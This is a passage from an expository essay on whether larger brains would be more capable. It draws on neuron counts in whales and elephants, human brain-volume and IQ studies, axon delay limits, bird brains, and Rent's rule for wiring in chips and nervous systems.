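Elephants and some whales have brains larger than the predicted optimum, so they seem to offer the missing test. The table gives their brain masses and cortical neuron counts, along with the usual averages for humans.

| Animal | Brain mass | Cortical neurons | Counting method | Animals counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | About 1,400 grams | About 16 billion | Suspended nuclei | 4 |
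| Northern minke whale | 2,684 grams | 3.2 billion | Suspended nuclei | 1 |
| Long-finned pilot whale | 3,062–4,618 grams | 37.2 billion | Microscope samples | 10 |
| African elephant | 4,619 grams | 5.6 billion | Suspended nuclei | 1 |

In *The elephant brain in numbers* (2014), Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues counted 257 billion neurons in an elephant's brain, three times the human number, but 97.5% of them were in the cerebellum. The researchers suggest that the extra cerebellar neurons may help control the trunk or process very low-pitched calls. The elephant's cortex was more than twice as heavy as a human cortex but had a third as many neurons.

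Elephants are a poor guide to what a larger primate brain could do, because prim
cortical neurons stay much more tightly packed in primates as brains grow. Under the scaling rule that Herculano-Houzel and colleagues found for primates, a primate cortex as heavy as an elephant's would have about 35 billion neurons, more than six times as many as the elephant has. If elephants are less able than people, their smaller number of cortical neurons could explain the difference even if size itself has no drawback.

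For whales, even the number of neurons is in dispute. Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues (2014), in *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, estimated that there are 37.2 billion neurons in the pilot whale's neocortex by counting cells under a microscope in small tissue samples and scaling up. They counted about 200 neurons in each animal, so each one represents almost 190 million in the whole neocortex. A count that small can still be accurate to within about 10%, but only if the samples are representative.

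Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, suspect that earlier counts of neurons in whale cortex were too high. They divided the cortex of one hemisphere into 148 blocks and counted the neurons in each with the suspended-nuclei method. Their total of 3.2 billion neurons for both hemispheres is a quarter of the 12.8 billion an earlier microscope study found in the same species. The group had also predicted, from related land mammals, that the pilot whale would have only about 3 billion, a twelfth of Mortensen and colleagues' figure.

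The new count is more thorough, but it covers half of one whale's brain and would be too low if the antibody that marks neurons missed many in the cortex. The antibody marked some 54 billion neurons in the cerebellum, so it works in whale tissue, but it may not work equally well on every type of neuron. The most direct way to resolve this would be to count the neurons of one pilot whale with both methods.

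The evidence from pilot whales depends on which neuron count is right. If they have 37 billion cortical neurons, more than twice the usual human figure, then either added neurons bring little benefit at that scale or something other than neuron number matters more. Mortensen and colleagues conclude that the number of neocortical neurons does not explain why humans are more able than whales. If pilot whales have only 3 billion, their count is closer to a baboon's, and we can learn almost nothing from their behavior about adding neurons to a human brain.

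Comparing abilities is no easier. *Genetic Mechanisms Underlying Cortical Evolution in Mammals* says elephants have long-term memory but rank below chimpanzees at recognizing themselves in a mirror and using tools. Mortensen and colleagues list self-recognition, cooperation and tool use among whales and dolphins, but note that great apes, elephants and even some birds show them too. These observations don't measure animals and people on a common scale, and tasks designed for hands may not suit animals with trunks or flippers.

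Large bodies complicate the comparison further. A minke whale weighs about 6.8 tonnes, roughly 100 times as much as a person, and its brain is 1.9 times as heavy as a human's. With the correction for body size from *A farewell to EQ*, the whale's brain is equivalent to about 0.55 of a human brain. With the exponent of two thirds often used for EQ, it is equivalent to 0.09. The milder correction comes from primates and may not apply to whales. Whales may also have evolved large brains to produce enough heat for the brain to keep working in cold water, a hypothesis described by Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues.

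The anatomy of these animals provides one test of the size models. Hofman's lines for primates predict that a brain the size of the minke whale's or the elephant's would have only about 350 cubic centimeters outside the neocortex. The real figures are about 630 grams in the whale and 1,740 in the elephant, and in both animals the cortex has slightly more gray matter than white. A mammal's brain can therefore exceed the predicted optimum without the neocortex crowding out the rest of the brain, which is the effect that defines that optimum. Whether a primate could do the same depends on how its neurons and wiring would change.

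### Brain volume and test scores in people

Comparing people avoids most of these problems, because people have the same kinds of neurons and can take the same tests. In *Are Bigger Brains Smarter?*, Nave, Jung and colleagues (2019) used brain scans and test scores from 13,608 adults over 40 in the UK Biobank, a large health study. They registered their analysis plan in advance and controlled for age, sex, height and genetic ancestry. The intelligence test had 13 reasoning questions and a two-minute limit.

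The correlation between brain volume and the test score was 0.19, and volume accounted for about 2% of the variation in scores. An extra 100 cubic centimeters went with a score 0.14 standard deviations higher, or about two points on an IQ scale. The short test is imprecise, and people who retook it often got different scores. Correcting for this raises the correlation to as much as 0.25.

Other estimates are similar. Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022), in *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, combined 194 independent samples totaling more than 26,000 people and found a correlation of 0.24. When they repeated the analysis with hundreds of reasonable choices of data and method, the results ranged from 0.10 to 0.37, but three quarters were no higher than 0.26. Selective reporting seems to have inflated the average somewhat. *Genetic variation, brain,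 and intelligence differences* cites a correlation of 0.276 from 18,426 UK Biobank participants, who overlap with Nave and colleagues' sample.

None of these correlations proves that extra volume causes higher scores. Genes or living conditions could affect both, and Nave and colleagues note that learning might change the brain. The same difference in volume also may not predict the same difference in scores when men are compared with women. The correlation between sex and volume in their sample implies that men's brains averaged about 175 cubic centimeters larger. At the rate measured across the sample, men should score about a quarter of a standard deviation higher, but the actual differences were small. Nave and colleagues suggest that other features, such as women's thicker cortex, may compensate.

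Two further results are relevant to the wiring and delay models. With the other tissues held constant, an extra cubic centimeter of gray matter was associated with about twice the difference in score that an extra cubic centimeter of white matter was. This fits the view that white matter is partly overhead, though volume is a crude measure of how well fibers work. Brain volume had no significant relationship with reaction time, but a brain with 10% more volume is only about 3% wider. The extra width would add less than 2 milliseconds to a 55-millisecond crossing between the hemispheres, which is probably too little for this test to detect.

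### Bends too small to reveal a peak

Nave and colleagues fitted a straight line, which assumes that each additional cubic centimeter of brain counts equally. They also plotted a smoothed curve and noted that the relationship seemed weaker or even absent at both extremes, but they reported no formal test for a curve. The plot is weak evidence of diminishing returns, because those would flatten only the upper end and few people are at either extreme. Pietschnig and colleagues averaged correlation coefficients, which measure how well a straight line fits, so their result cannot reveal a curve.

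Even a clear bend in the curve would not show which brain size is best. The table compares four curves that all have Nave and colleagues' slope, 0.14 standard deviations per 100 cubic centimeters, at a volume of 1,400 cubic centimeters. It shows each curve's predicted gain in score over a brain of that size. The predictions assume, purely for illustration, that volume causes the whole difference.

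| Shape of curve | Fall in slope from 1,200 to 1,600 cubic centimeters | Gain at 1,700 | Gain at 3,500 | Gain at 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | None | 0.42 | 2.9 | 5.0 |
| Square root | 13% | 0.40 | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| Logarithm | 25% | 0.38 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| Parabola with a peak at 3,500 | 17% | 0.39 | 1.5 | 0.7 |

For a very large human brain of 1,700 cubic centimeters, the four predictions differ by only 0.04 standard deviations, or less than one IQ point. They differ widely only at sizes that no human brain reaches. Within the human range, the logarithmic curve bends more than the parabola even though only the parabola has a peak, so a stronger bend does not mean that a peak is nearer.

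Larger samples would help only a little. If brain volume has a standard deviation of about 140 cubic centimeters, as Nave and colleagues' figures imply, a study would need roughly 85,000 people for an 80% chance of detecting the parabola's bend. The UK Biobank aims to scan 100,000, so a study using its scans might detect the bend. But a brain of 3,500 cubic centimeters would be 15 standard deviations above the average, and researchers would still have to assume the curve's shape over that whole range.

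## Which limits come from evolution and which from slow wires

Nobody can test a primate brain two or three times the size of ours, so the case for a limit near that size depends on the assumptions in the models. Some apply only to primates whose brains keep growing along present trends. Others apply to most or all animals with neurons, and one applies to any machine.

| Assumption | Models that rely on it | What it applies to |
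|---|---|---|
| Parts of the brain keep growing at the rates seen in living species | Hofman; Prothero and Sundsten | Primates with the present layout |
| Neurons keep their present size and spacing | All of them, at least implicitly | Mammals, but not birds |
| An axon has to be thicker to conduct faster | Cochrane and colleagues; Wen and Chklovskii | All known nervous systems |
| A synapse takes about 2 milliseconds | Cochrane and colleagues | Chemical synapses |
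| A slower response is a worse one | Cochrane and colleagues; Wen and Chklovskii | Anything that has to react in time |
| Parts take up room, and signals take time to cross it | All of them | Every physical network |

Sandberg (1999) made a similar distinction in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* when reviewing the limits on planet-sized computers. How fast a living thing acts depends partly on its ancestry and the materials available to evolution. Signal delay between distant parts affects any large system, and it matters more when the parts are faster because they do more while a signal travels.

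### What neurons are made of

The axon would probably be the hardest part for evolution to change. Neurons produce pulses with ion channels, proteins in the cell membrane that open to let charged atoms through. Heat sometimes makes a channel open at random, so a neuron needs many of them to signal reliably, but a thin axon has room for only a few.

*The Limits of Intelligence* (Fox, 2011), the Scientific American survey in which Laughlin and Balasubramanian predicted diminishing returns, describes calculations by Laughlin's group of what happens as axons get thinner. At 150 to 200 nanometers thick, an axon becomes impossibly noisy, because a single ion channel that opens by accident can set off a pulse. The brain's thinnest axons probably fire about six accidental pulses a second, and slightly thinner ones would fire more than 100. Stiffer channels would open by accident less often but take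 more energy to operate.

This noise mainly limits the fine wiring of gray matter. A typical axon in the human corpus callosum is about three times as thick as the minimum set by noise, so it could be thinner if it didn't also have to carry signals quickly.

Evolution has greatly improved long axons before, by insulating them with myelin. Cochrane and colleagues give a speed of 20 meters per second for the squid's giant axon, which has no myelin and can be a millimeter thick. Myelinated axons reach similar speeds at diameters of 1 to 5 micrometers, with less than a ten-thousandth of the cross-sectional area. Another improvement of that size would need a better insulator, or perhaps a conducting polymer. Evolution probably can't produce metal wire. Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021), in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, point out that bacteria can make microscopic metal crystals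 but have no way to join them into continuous metal.

Electrical synapses, which pass current directly from cell to cell, are faster than chemical ones and respond in less than 0.1 milliseconds. Cochrane and colleagues regard the slowness of chemical synapses as a tradeoff for learning. On a 14-centimeter route with four synapses and axons that conduct at 5 meters per second, replacing chemical synapses with electrical ones would cut the total delay only from 36 to about 28 milliseconds, because most of the delay comes from the axons.

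### Smaller neurons, as in birds

Neurons can be packed much more tightly than they are in mammals. Olkowicz and colleagues (2016), in *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain*, counted neurons with the suspended-nuclei method and found that parrots and songbirds have, on average, twice as many as primates with brains of the same mass. Many of these neurons are in the pallium, the part of the forebrain that includes the cortex in mammals. The highest count in a parrot's pallium was 3.14 billion (Lewis, 2016, *Bird Brains Have Numerous Neurons*), about the same as in the cortex of a minke whale, whose brain is roughly 100 times as heavy.

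*Why birds are smart* (Güntürkün, Pusch and Rose, 2024) concludes from reviews of many cognitive tasks that crows and parrots, with brains of 5 to 20 grams, match chimpanzees, with brains of about 400 grams. Densely packed neurons explain only part of this, because a raven has 1.2 billion neurons in its pallium and a chimpanzee has 7.4 billion. Energy seems to be less of an obstacle than one might expect, since a pigeon's neurons use about a third as much as a mammal's.

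Smaller neurons relax the limit on gray matter volume and shorten the paths between cells. Ruhr University Bochum reports that neurons are 1.82 times closer together in pigeons than in humans, and that pigeons responded faster than humans in a task that required quick switching between groups of neurons. The closer spacing might explain the faster responses, but pigeons and humans differ in many other ways.

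The gain for a large brain would be smaller, because its long axons would still need room. Neurons 1.82 times closer together take up about a sixth of the volume. If the gray matter of the human cortex shrank that much while its long axons kept their number and thickness, the cortex and its white matter would shrink from 1,150 to about 450 cubic centimeters, according to the earlier formula for a brain with gray and white matter. White matter would make up 75% of the remaining volume. Signals would take 27% less time to cross it, rather than 45% less, because its width would shrink less than the spacing between neurons.

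Filling the space saved by bird-like neurons with thicker axons would not help much either. Delays would be a third shorter than today's, and even thicker axons could not cut them by more than 37%. Bird-like neurons would therefore allow a much more compact brain, but slow axons would soon limit its speed.

Smaller neurons may also be less capable. *Large and fast human pyramidal neurons associate with intelligence* found that people whose neurons had larger dendrites and faster-rising pulses had higher IQ scores, though this correlation can't show that shrinking the cells would lower scores. *Neural Processes Underlying Tool Use in Humans, Macaques, and Corvids* argues that birds need more neurons for the same computation because they lack pyramidal cells with long fibers. This claim is hard to reconcile with ravens matching chimpanzees with a sixth as many neurons.

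Nobody knows how well the bird design would work in a large brain. *High associative neuron numbers could drive cognitive performance in corvid species* (Ströckens et al., 2022) reports that pallial mass in songbirds and parrots grows in proportion to the number of neurons, which is encouraging. But even the largest known birds, at 600 kilograms, had brains of only 123 grams. Chappell suggests that the need to fly favored light brains with small neurons. That would explain why birds evolved this design, but it leaves open whether mammals could.

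### Modules, proportions and fast axons

A larger brain could also divide its work among more independent modules. Mark Changizi, a theoretical neurobiologist, told Fox that brains already do this as they grow, to make up for their falling connection density. He sees the many specialized areas of a large brain as a way to cope with its size rather than a sign of intelligence.

Modules save both wire and time but weaken the links between distant parts. The extra relays need not be a serious problem, because Hofman estimates that each module in the human cortex connects to about a thousand others, which puts most pairs about two steps apart. With ten times as many modules and the same number of links per module, the path-length formula gives about 2.3 steps. Link capacity is the tighter limit, since each link would have to carry messages for more pairs of modules.

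Changing the brain's proportions would affect Hofman's limit most directly, because he calculated his peak by extrapolating from present proportions. Those proportions vary widely among animals. *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit* reports 1.6 neurons in the pallium for each neuron in the cerebellum in parrots, 0.98 in songbirds, 0.7 in other birds and 0.26 in mammals. It describes the mammalian ratio as constant, but based on neuron counts, the ratio is only about 0.02 in the elephant and 0.06 in the minke whale.

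A brain with a smaller neocortex for its size would have more room for everything else and so avoid Hofman's peak, but it would have less of the tissue that probably matters most for flexible thought. New proportions may also need new wiring, since parrots also have an unusually large midbrain relay between the pallium and the cerebellum.

Adding fast axons would shorten delays without changing the layout, but they would take up more space, as the earlier calculations showed, and use more energy. Balasubramanian told Fox that doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use but makes pulses only about 40% faster. That is the speed gain expected for axons without myelin, so the trade-off should be better for myelinated axons.

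### Whether a mind has to be quick

Cochrane and colleagues include a minimum reaction time among their limits because an animal has to avoid danger. In Fox's example, signals take over 100 times as long to cross an elephant's brain as a honeybee's, and they are also slow to reach the elephant's feet, so it relies less on reflexes and has to plan its steps.

This deadline comes from the animal's surroundings rather than its neurons. A mind without predators could take an hour to solve a problem that takes us ten minutes. In a brain with one long axon per neuron, delay grows as the square root of the number of neurons, so a brain that tolerated twice the delay could have four times as many neurons. With ten times the delay, it could have 100 times as many, and a signal would still cross it in about a fifth of a second.

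Such a brain would be about 1.4 meters wide. Cochrane and colleagues estimate that blood vessels would fill more than half of it. Its blood supply might therefore become a problem before its speed did. Its local circuits would run as fast as ours, and it could handle emergencies through some short routes, much as our spinal cord handles reflexes.

Sandberg makes the same point about machines, which don't have to be compact if users can accept longer delays. A later post on his blog, *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, calculates that a computer the size of a planet could complete about 25 cycles a second if light had to cross it in each cycle.

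Giving brains more time to answer would change some of the size estimates but not others. Cochrane and colleagues measure information processed per unit of time, so a slow brain scores badly by definition. Their penalty for distance would largely disappear if they scored the quality of the final answer instead. Hofman's calculation doesn't include time, so a longer deadline would not move his peak.

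Slow wires might limit even a brain that never had to react quickly. The strongest reason to think so is that its neurons would still need good timing. Whether a synapse strengthens can depend on timing differences of a few tens of milliseconds, and neurons respond best to inputs that arrive together. *Biological detail and graph structure in network neuroscience* (2025) notes that conduction delays can change how this kind of learning affects synchrony and that they shape the rhythms linking distant brain areas.

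These mechanisms need signals to arrive at the right time relative to each other, so a delay of 200 milliseconds does no harm if it is consistent and the other inputs are equally late. Real brains can partly adjust for distance. A 2003 study by Salami and colleagues, cited in *Prospective Messaging* (2024), found that differences in myelination keep the delay between thalamus and cortex constant over different distances. Delays can also be useful. *Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning* (2025) cites work in which artificial spiking networks that learned their own delays could do the same job with fewer neurons.

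Consistent timing is harder to maintain over long distances. If travel times vary by 10%, a 20-millisecond delay is off by 2 milliseconds, but a 200-millisecond delay is off by 20, which is as wide as the whole learning window in young rodents. Besides more time to think, a very large brain would therefore need more uniform axons or synapses with more tolerant learning rules.

Brains may need to be fast partly because they control bodies. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, describes Buzsáki's suggestion that muscles set the brain's timing, because the proteins that move them work at similar speeds in all mammals. Jiang uses this to argue that a mind much faster than ours would be hard to build. If the suggestion is right, a mind with no muscles to control might also be able to run more slowly.

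### Several brains instead of one

Another way to avoid long wires is to use more brains of the present size. The size models make this look attractive. Cochrane and colleagues' figures imply that doubling a brain's volume would raise its processing rate by 25 to 43%, while two separate brains would double it if they could divide the work perfectly. By Hofman's measure, one brain of 2,800 cubic centimeters has 354 cubic centimeters outside the neocortex, while two brains of 1,400 have a total of 526.

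Fox ends his survey by noting that honeybees achieve more as a colony than any bee could alone, and that people pool their intelligence through conversation, writing and the internet.

The weakness is the slow connection between brains. Jiang cites a survey by Zheng and Meister which estimates that human behavior, including speech and typing, conveys around 10 bits of useful information per second. Cochrane and colleagues estimate that the optic nerve carries about 100 million bits per second. The two figures measure different things, since the lower one counts only choices that affect the outcome of a task, but they differ by a factor of about 10 million.

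People can communicate with so few bits partly because they already share so much knowledge. As Jiang notes, a short sentence can convey a great deal to someone who knows the language and the situation. Short sentences work well for dividing up a project or passing on a conclusion, but badly when the solution depends on combining many details that each person only partly understands, because those details are slow to put into words.

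Studies of individual brains give some evidence that close connection matters. Fox reports that Martijn van den Heuvel found higher IQs in people with shorter paths between brain areas, and that Edward Bullmore and colleagues, in a study of 29 people, found the best working memory in those with the most direct communication. Bullmore concluded that "you can't simply minimize wiring." Both results are correlations, and neither study compares one large brain with several small ones.

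Some writers go further and claim that a mind spread too widely would stop being a single mind. *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space* argues that a mind can't "be of one mind" if much of it doesn't know the current situation. But every part of a human brain is already tens of milliseconds behind some of the others, so a single mind can tolerate some lag, and the question is how much.

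Bennett (2026), in *Spacetime Bounds on Consciousness*, offers a way to calculate it. He assumes that the parts of a conscious moment must exchange signals in both directions within a window of time θ. If signals travel at speed v, the system can be at most this wide:

D ≤ κ × v × θ

The factor κ is 1 if every part communicates through a central hub and ½ if every part must reach every other directly. With a window of 100 milliseconds and axons that conduct at 5 meters per second, the limit is 50 centimeters with a hub and 25 centimeters without one. Even the smaller limit would allow a brain with more than five times our volume. With a window of 20 milliseconds, the limit with a hub would be 10 centimeters, less than the width of a human brain, so whether slow axons rule out larger brains depends almost entirely on the window.

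Bennett says the bound fails if conscious experience doesn't require this kind of exchange. The bound also concerns consciousness rather than ability. For example, the theory may rule out consciousness in an ant colony, but ant colonies can still find food.

### How near the limit is

Hofman sees no path of gradual improvement "within the limits of the existing 'Bauplan'", or body plan, which leaves open what a different layout could do. Cochrane and colleagues argue more broadly that nothing built from neurons could be much more capable than the human brain.

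They argue that a tenfold improvement would require better axons, synapses, pulses, cooling and energy supply, all at once. That may be true of a tenfold gain in speed, but the broader claim doesn't follow from their model. Their list leaves out denser packing, which birds have already achieved, and a brain could be much more capable than ours with far less than a tenfold gain.

The researchers in Fox's survey mostly expect trade-offs rather than a hard limit. Karbowski said that improving one feature of a brain makes another worse. Heinrich Reichert, a developmental neurobiologist, stressed that evolution has to work with parts that have existed for half a billion years, which limits the brains it can produce but not what neurons could do in principle.

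The neurobiologist Gerhard Roth gave a reason to think that the basic design of brains is close to the best possible. He finds the same basic circuits for tasks such as smell and navigation in bees, octopuses, crows and mammals, although their brains are otherwise very different. Separate lineages may have arrived at these circuits because there is little left to improve in them, or because they were the easiest to evolve. Even with the same basic circuits, birds pack their neurons far more tightly than mammals do, which suggests that other parts of the design can still improve.

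Bostrom and colleagues are more optimistic about larger brains. They suggest asking why evolution hasn't already produced a given enhancement. They have a good answer for brain growth: a bigger brain needed more food when food was scarce and made birth more dangerous, but modern farming and cesarean sections have eased both problems. Moderately more growth before birth or in infancy might therefore be worthwhile now even though it wasn't for our ancestors. Their argument doesn't address wiring or delay, which better food and safer births wouldn't change.

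## Rent's rule and wiring growth in brains and computer chips

Computer chips are made of very different materials from brains, but their designers also have to find room for more wiring as circuits grow. They describe the growth with Rent's rule, which gives the number of wires that cross the boundary of a block within a circuit:

T = t × g^p

Here g is the number of elements in the block, such as logic gates (small circuits that combine a few on-off signals into one), T is the number of wires crossing the block's boundary, t is the average number of wires on a single element, and p is the Rent exponent. With t = 4 and p = 0.75, about 711 wires cross the boundary of a block of 1,000 gates, and about 126,000 cross that of a block of a million. The larger block has 1,000 times as many gates but only about 178 times as many wires crossing its boundary.

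The exponent is higher when distant parts of a circuit communicate more. Course notes from the University of Cambridge give two extreme cases. A shift register, a chain that passes data from each element to the next, has an exponent of 0, because lengthening it adds no wires leading out of it. A set of components with no wires between them has an exponent of 1, because every wire leaves the block. Most ordinary circuits have exponents between about 0.5 and 0.7.

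If each element in a flat grid connects only to its neighbors, the number of wires leaving a square block of g elements grows with the block's perimeter, as g^(1/2). For a cubic block in a three-dimensional grid, it grows with the surface area, as g^(2/3). Ozaktas (2004), in *Information flow and interconnections in computing*, extends this pattern to any network, giving one with Rent exponent p a dimension of 1/(1 − p). A circuit with p = 0.75 is connected like a four-dimensional grid, so building it in two or three dimensions requires making some of its wires longer.

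### How engineers found the rule and measure the exponent

E. F. Rent, an IBM employee, described the pattern in two internal memos in late 1960. The memos covered the company's 1410 and 1401 computers, which had their transistors on plug-in cards. Rent counted circuits and connectors, leaving out unused circuits and any connectors that only passed signals through, and plotted the counts by hand on logarithmic graph paper. Rent described some of the points from the 1401 as "quite scattered". Lanzerotti, Fiorenza and Rand (2005) first published the memos, in *Microminiature packaging and integrated circuitry*. From the line Rent drew, they calculated that the number of connectors grew as the number of circuits to the power 0.67.

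Other engineers learned of the rule from a 1971 paper by B. S. Landman and R. L. Russo, who measured p by repeated partitioning. This method splits a circuit into two roughly equal halves, cutting as few wires as possible, then splits each half the same way, and so on. At each stage, the engineer counts the elements in each block and the wires leaving it. The exponent p is the slope of wires against elements on a graph with logarithmic axes. For example, if blocks of 256 gates have 238 outside wires on average and blocks of 512 have 400, doubling the block multiplies the wires by 1.68, or about 2^0.75, so p is about 0.75.

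Landman and Russo also found that the largest blocks have fewer outside wires than the rule predicts, so engineers usually leave those blocks out of the fit. The exponent varies with the type of circuit, and Lanzerotti and colleagues list values from 0.12 for a memory chip to 0.99 for one test circuit.

### Why wires get longer

Donath (1979), in *Placement and average interconnection lengths of computer logic*, showed how to estimate wire length from this kind of partitioning. The reasoning starts by dividing a flat chip of g elements into blocks of b elements. There are g/b blocks, and each has about b^p outside wires if we ignore the constant t. A wire to a neighboring block is about as long as a block is wide, or b^(1/2), so the total length of these wires is:

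(g/b) × b^p × b^(1/2) = g × b^(p − 1/2)

If p is below 1/2, larger blocks contribute less wire, so short wires dominate and the average length hardly changes as the chip grows. If p is above 1/2, larger blocks contribute more, so the longest wires dominate and the average length depends on the size of the whole chip:

Average length ∝ g^(p − 1/2)

In a solid cube, a block of b elements is only b^(1/3) wide, so the average length grows as g^(p − 2/3) if p is above 2/3.

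Donath's formula gives an upper bound on wire length, and the wires in actual layouts were about half that long. But halving every length doesn't change how fast lengths grow as elements are added. The table shows the effect of a thousandfold increase in elements, with length measured in steps between neighboring elements.

| Rent exponent | Wire length, flat chip | Wire length, solid cube | Volume per element, solid cube |
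|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.0 times | No growth | No growth |
| 0.75 | 5.6 times | 1.8 times | 2.4 times |
| 0.9 | 16 times | 5 times | 11 times |
| 1 | 32 times | 10 times | 32 times |

The last column accounts for wires of constant thickness, which take up space and push the elements apart. By Ozaktas's formulas, the cube's volume grows as g^(3p/2) when p is above 2/3. At p = 1, this is the 3/2 power that Braitenberg derived for a brain with one brain-wide fiber per neuron. At p = 2/3, volume grows only in proportion to the number of elements, as it does with purely local wiring.

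Any three-dimensional network with a Rent exponent above 2/3, not just a brain, therefore needs more space per element as it grows, unless its wires get thinner.

Optical links take up space even though beams of light can pass through one another. Ozaktas reports that diffraction, the spreading of light, sets a minimum total volume equal to the combined length of the links times the square of the wavelength. At a wavelength of 1 micrometer, each link needs on average as much room as a fiber with a cross-section of 1 square micrometer, the size Braitenberg assumed for axons. Replacing axons with optical links would make a brain much faster but not necessarily smaller.

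### Comparing a worm, a chip and the human brain

In *Efficient Physical Embedding of Topologically Complex Information Processing Networks*, Bassett, Greenfield and colleagues (2010) tested whether nervous systems also follow Rent's rule. They compared a standard test circuit of 440 logic gates with 277 neurons of the nematode worm *C. elegans* and with two networks of human brain regions.

One human network linked pairs of regions whose gray matter volumes varied together across 259 people, which is only an indirect sign of a connection. The other linked regions joined by fiber routes that diffusion imaging traced in five people.

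They measured the Rent exponent in two ways. The first, partitioning, ignores where the nodes are. The second places 5,000 boxes of random size over the physical layout and counts the nodes inside each box and the links crossing its boundary. In theory, the box exponent of these networks can be no lower than the partition exponent, and the two are equal in the most efficient layout.

| Network | Nodes | Partition exponent | Box exponent |
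|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | 440 | 0.73 ± 0.04 | 0.90 |
| Worm | 277 | 0.77 ± 0.06 | 0.74 |
| Human, gray matter volumes | 104 | 0.75 ± 0.07 | 0.83 |
| Human, diffusion imaging | 1,000 | 0.78 ± 0.07 | 0.78 |

The partition exponents are similar and correspond to about four dimensions. All the networks also have modules containing smaller modules. But the partition exponent barely distinguishes the worm's neural network from a random one. When Bassett and colleagues rewired the worm's neurons at random, the exponent was 0.79, well within the margin of error of the real network's.

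To test how close each layout was to minimal wiring, they kept the nodes in place and rewired them with the same number of links. They first joined all the nodes with as little wire as possible, then added the next shortest links. The table compares average link lengths, again measured in steps between neighboring nodes.

| Network | Shortest rewiring | Actual network | Random rewiring |
|---|---|---|---|
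| Chip | 1.2 | 7.8 | 10.9 |
| Worm | 1.3 | 53 | 88 |
| Human, gray matter volumes | 1.9 | 3.0 | 12.0 |
| Human, diffusion imaging | 2.2 | 4.6 | 10.9 |

All four networks could be rewired to use less wire, but only by losing long links. This rewiring lowered their partition exponents to between 0.43 and 0.59. Bassett and colleagues conclude that brains and chips are wired economically but use some extra wire to allow richer connections.

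This conclusion fits the human networks much better than the others. Their links are about 1.6 and 2.1 times as long as in the shortest rewiring, while the chip's are more than 6 times as long and the worm's about 40 times. Bassett and colleagues attribute the worm's long links to the need to reach its whole body. A fairer test keeps the links and moves the neurons, so the network can still do the same work. *Spatial Embedding Imposes Constraints on the Network Architectures of Neural Systems* (2018) cites a study that found a layout for the worm with 48% less wiring.

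### Predicting white matter from the Rent exponent

Bassett and colleagues also used the human exponents to predict how white matter grows across mammals. They assumed that the number of long fibers is proportional to the cross-section of the white matter, or W^(2/3), where W is its volume. They also assumed that the number of processing elements is proportional to gray matter volume, G. Rent's rule then gives:

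W^(2/3) ∝ G^p, and therefore W ∝ G^(3p/2)

The two human box exponents predict white matter exponents of 1.24 and 1.17, within the range that anatomists have measured. An exponent from one species thus seems to explain a trend across many. Unlike some earlier explanations, this one does not require every patch of cortex to contain the same number of neurons.

The match depends on treating gray matter volume as the number of elements. If the elements are neurons, the growth rates that Ventura-Antunes and colleagues found imply a Rent exponent of 0.72 in primates and 1.33 in rodents. An exponent above 1 makes no sense, because a large enough block would have more outside wires than its elements have in total. The rodent value is probably this high because fibers thicken in larger rodent brains, which Rent's rule doesn't include.

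Imaging resolution is another problem. Each of the 1,000 regions would contain around 16 million neurons, and the network leaves out all the wiring within each region. The coarser network has only 104 regions, and its exponent was fitted over a narrow range of sizes, using only boxes that contained fewer than half of those regions. Diffusion imaging also misses some long fibers, which can make the exponent too low. The two human estimates differ only slightly, but the difference changes the predicted growth of white matter by almost half the spread among published studies.

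### What the similarity shows

Brains and chips may both follow Rent's rule because evolution and engineers both had to limit wiring while keeping useful distant connections. *Evolution of Brains and Computers* interprets the similarity as convergent design under this pressure.

But the rule also appears in networks that don't compute. *Embedding of biological distribution networks with differing environmental constraints* (2016) found box exponents of about 0.51 to 0.59 in blood vessels and fungi, and *Network architecture of energy landscapes in mesoscopic quantum systems* (2018) lists the London Underground as another example. These networks also benefit from short links, so they are compatible with a shared pressure to economize on connections, but they show that Rent's rule is not specific to information processing.

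*The interpretation and application of Rent's rule* (Christie and Stroobandt, 2000) proposes an even simpler explanation, that the rule follows whenever a circuit is statistically uniform, meaning that average wire length and the number of connections per gate are the same throughout. Ozaktas also credits Donath with showing that the rule follows from designing circuits hierarchically. Finding a power law in a brain is therefore weak evidence that evolution optimized its wiring. The size of the exponent and the amount of wire saved are more informative.

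Brains also seem to differ from chips in how the number of wires declines with length. Under Rent's rule, the number of wires of a given length falls as a power of that length, so long wires remain common enough to fill most of the space when the Rent exponent p is high. In brains the number seems to fall much more steeply, at an exponential rate. In *The exponential distance rule-based network model predicts topology*, Péntek and Ercsey-Ravasz (2025) measured this decline in the fruit fly, adding to the evidence from mice and macaques. Ozaktas points out that a network in which long wires are exponentially rare behaves like one with only local links. If the decline is at least as steep in larger brains, their Rent exponent should approach 2/3 for large blocks, and the space taken up by wiring per neuron would then stop growing.

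### Testing the rule in the fruit fly

Maps of individual neurons avoid the resolution problem. Scheffer, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *A connectome and analysis of the adult Drosophila central brain*, mapped about 25,000 neurons in a fruit fly and compared its brain regions with human-made circuits. They counted the synaptic sending sites in a region as its elements, and the neurons with synapses both inside and outside the region as its outside wires.

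Almost all the regions had exponents of roughly 0.5 to 0.7, the range for circuits that engineers pack as tightly as possible. The main exception, the ellipsoid body, had slightly fewer outside connections than that range predicts for its number of synapses, perhaps because many of its neurons connect to one another. Scheffer and colleagues suggest that fly brains and engineered circuits are similar because tight packing saves time, energy and material in both.

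The test is lenient. Scheffer and colleagues give the constant t as typically 1 to 4, so with exponents of 0.5 to 0.7, a region with a million sending sites could have anywhere from 1,000 to about 63,000 outside connections and still fit Rent's rule. They also used regions that anatomists had already defined instead of partitioning the whole network.

Two networks can both fit Rent's rule and still be very different. In the same map, three quarters of the fly's neuron pairs are connected through fewer than three intermediate neurons, even without counting weak connections. In a test circuit with roughly as many nodes, a typical pair is separated by 60 others. A gate connects to only a few other gates, while a typical neuron exchanges signals with hundreds of others.

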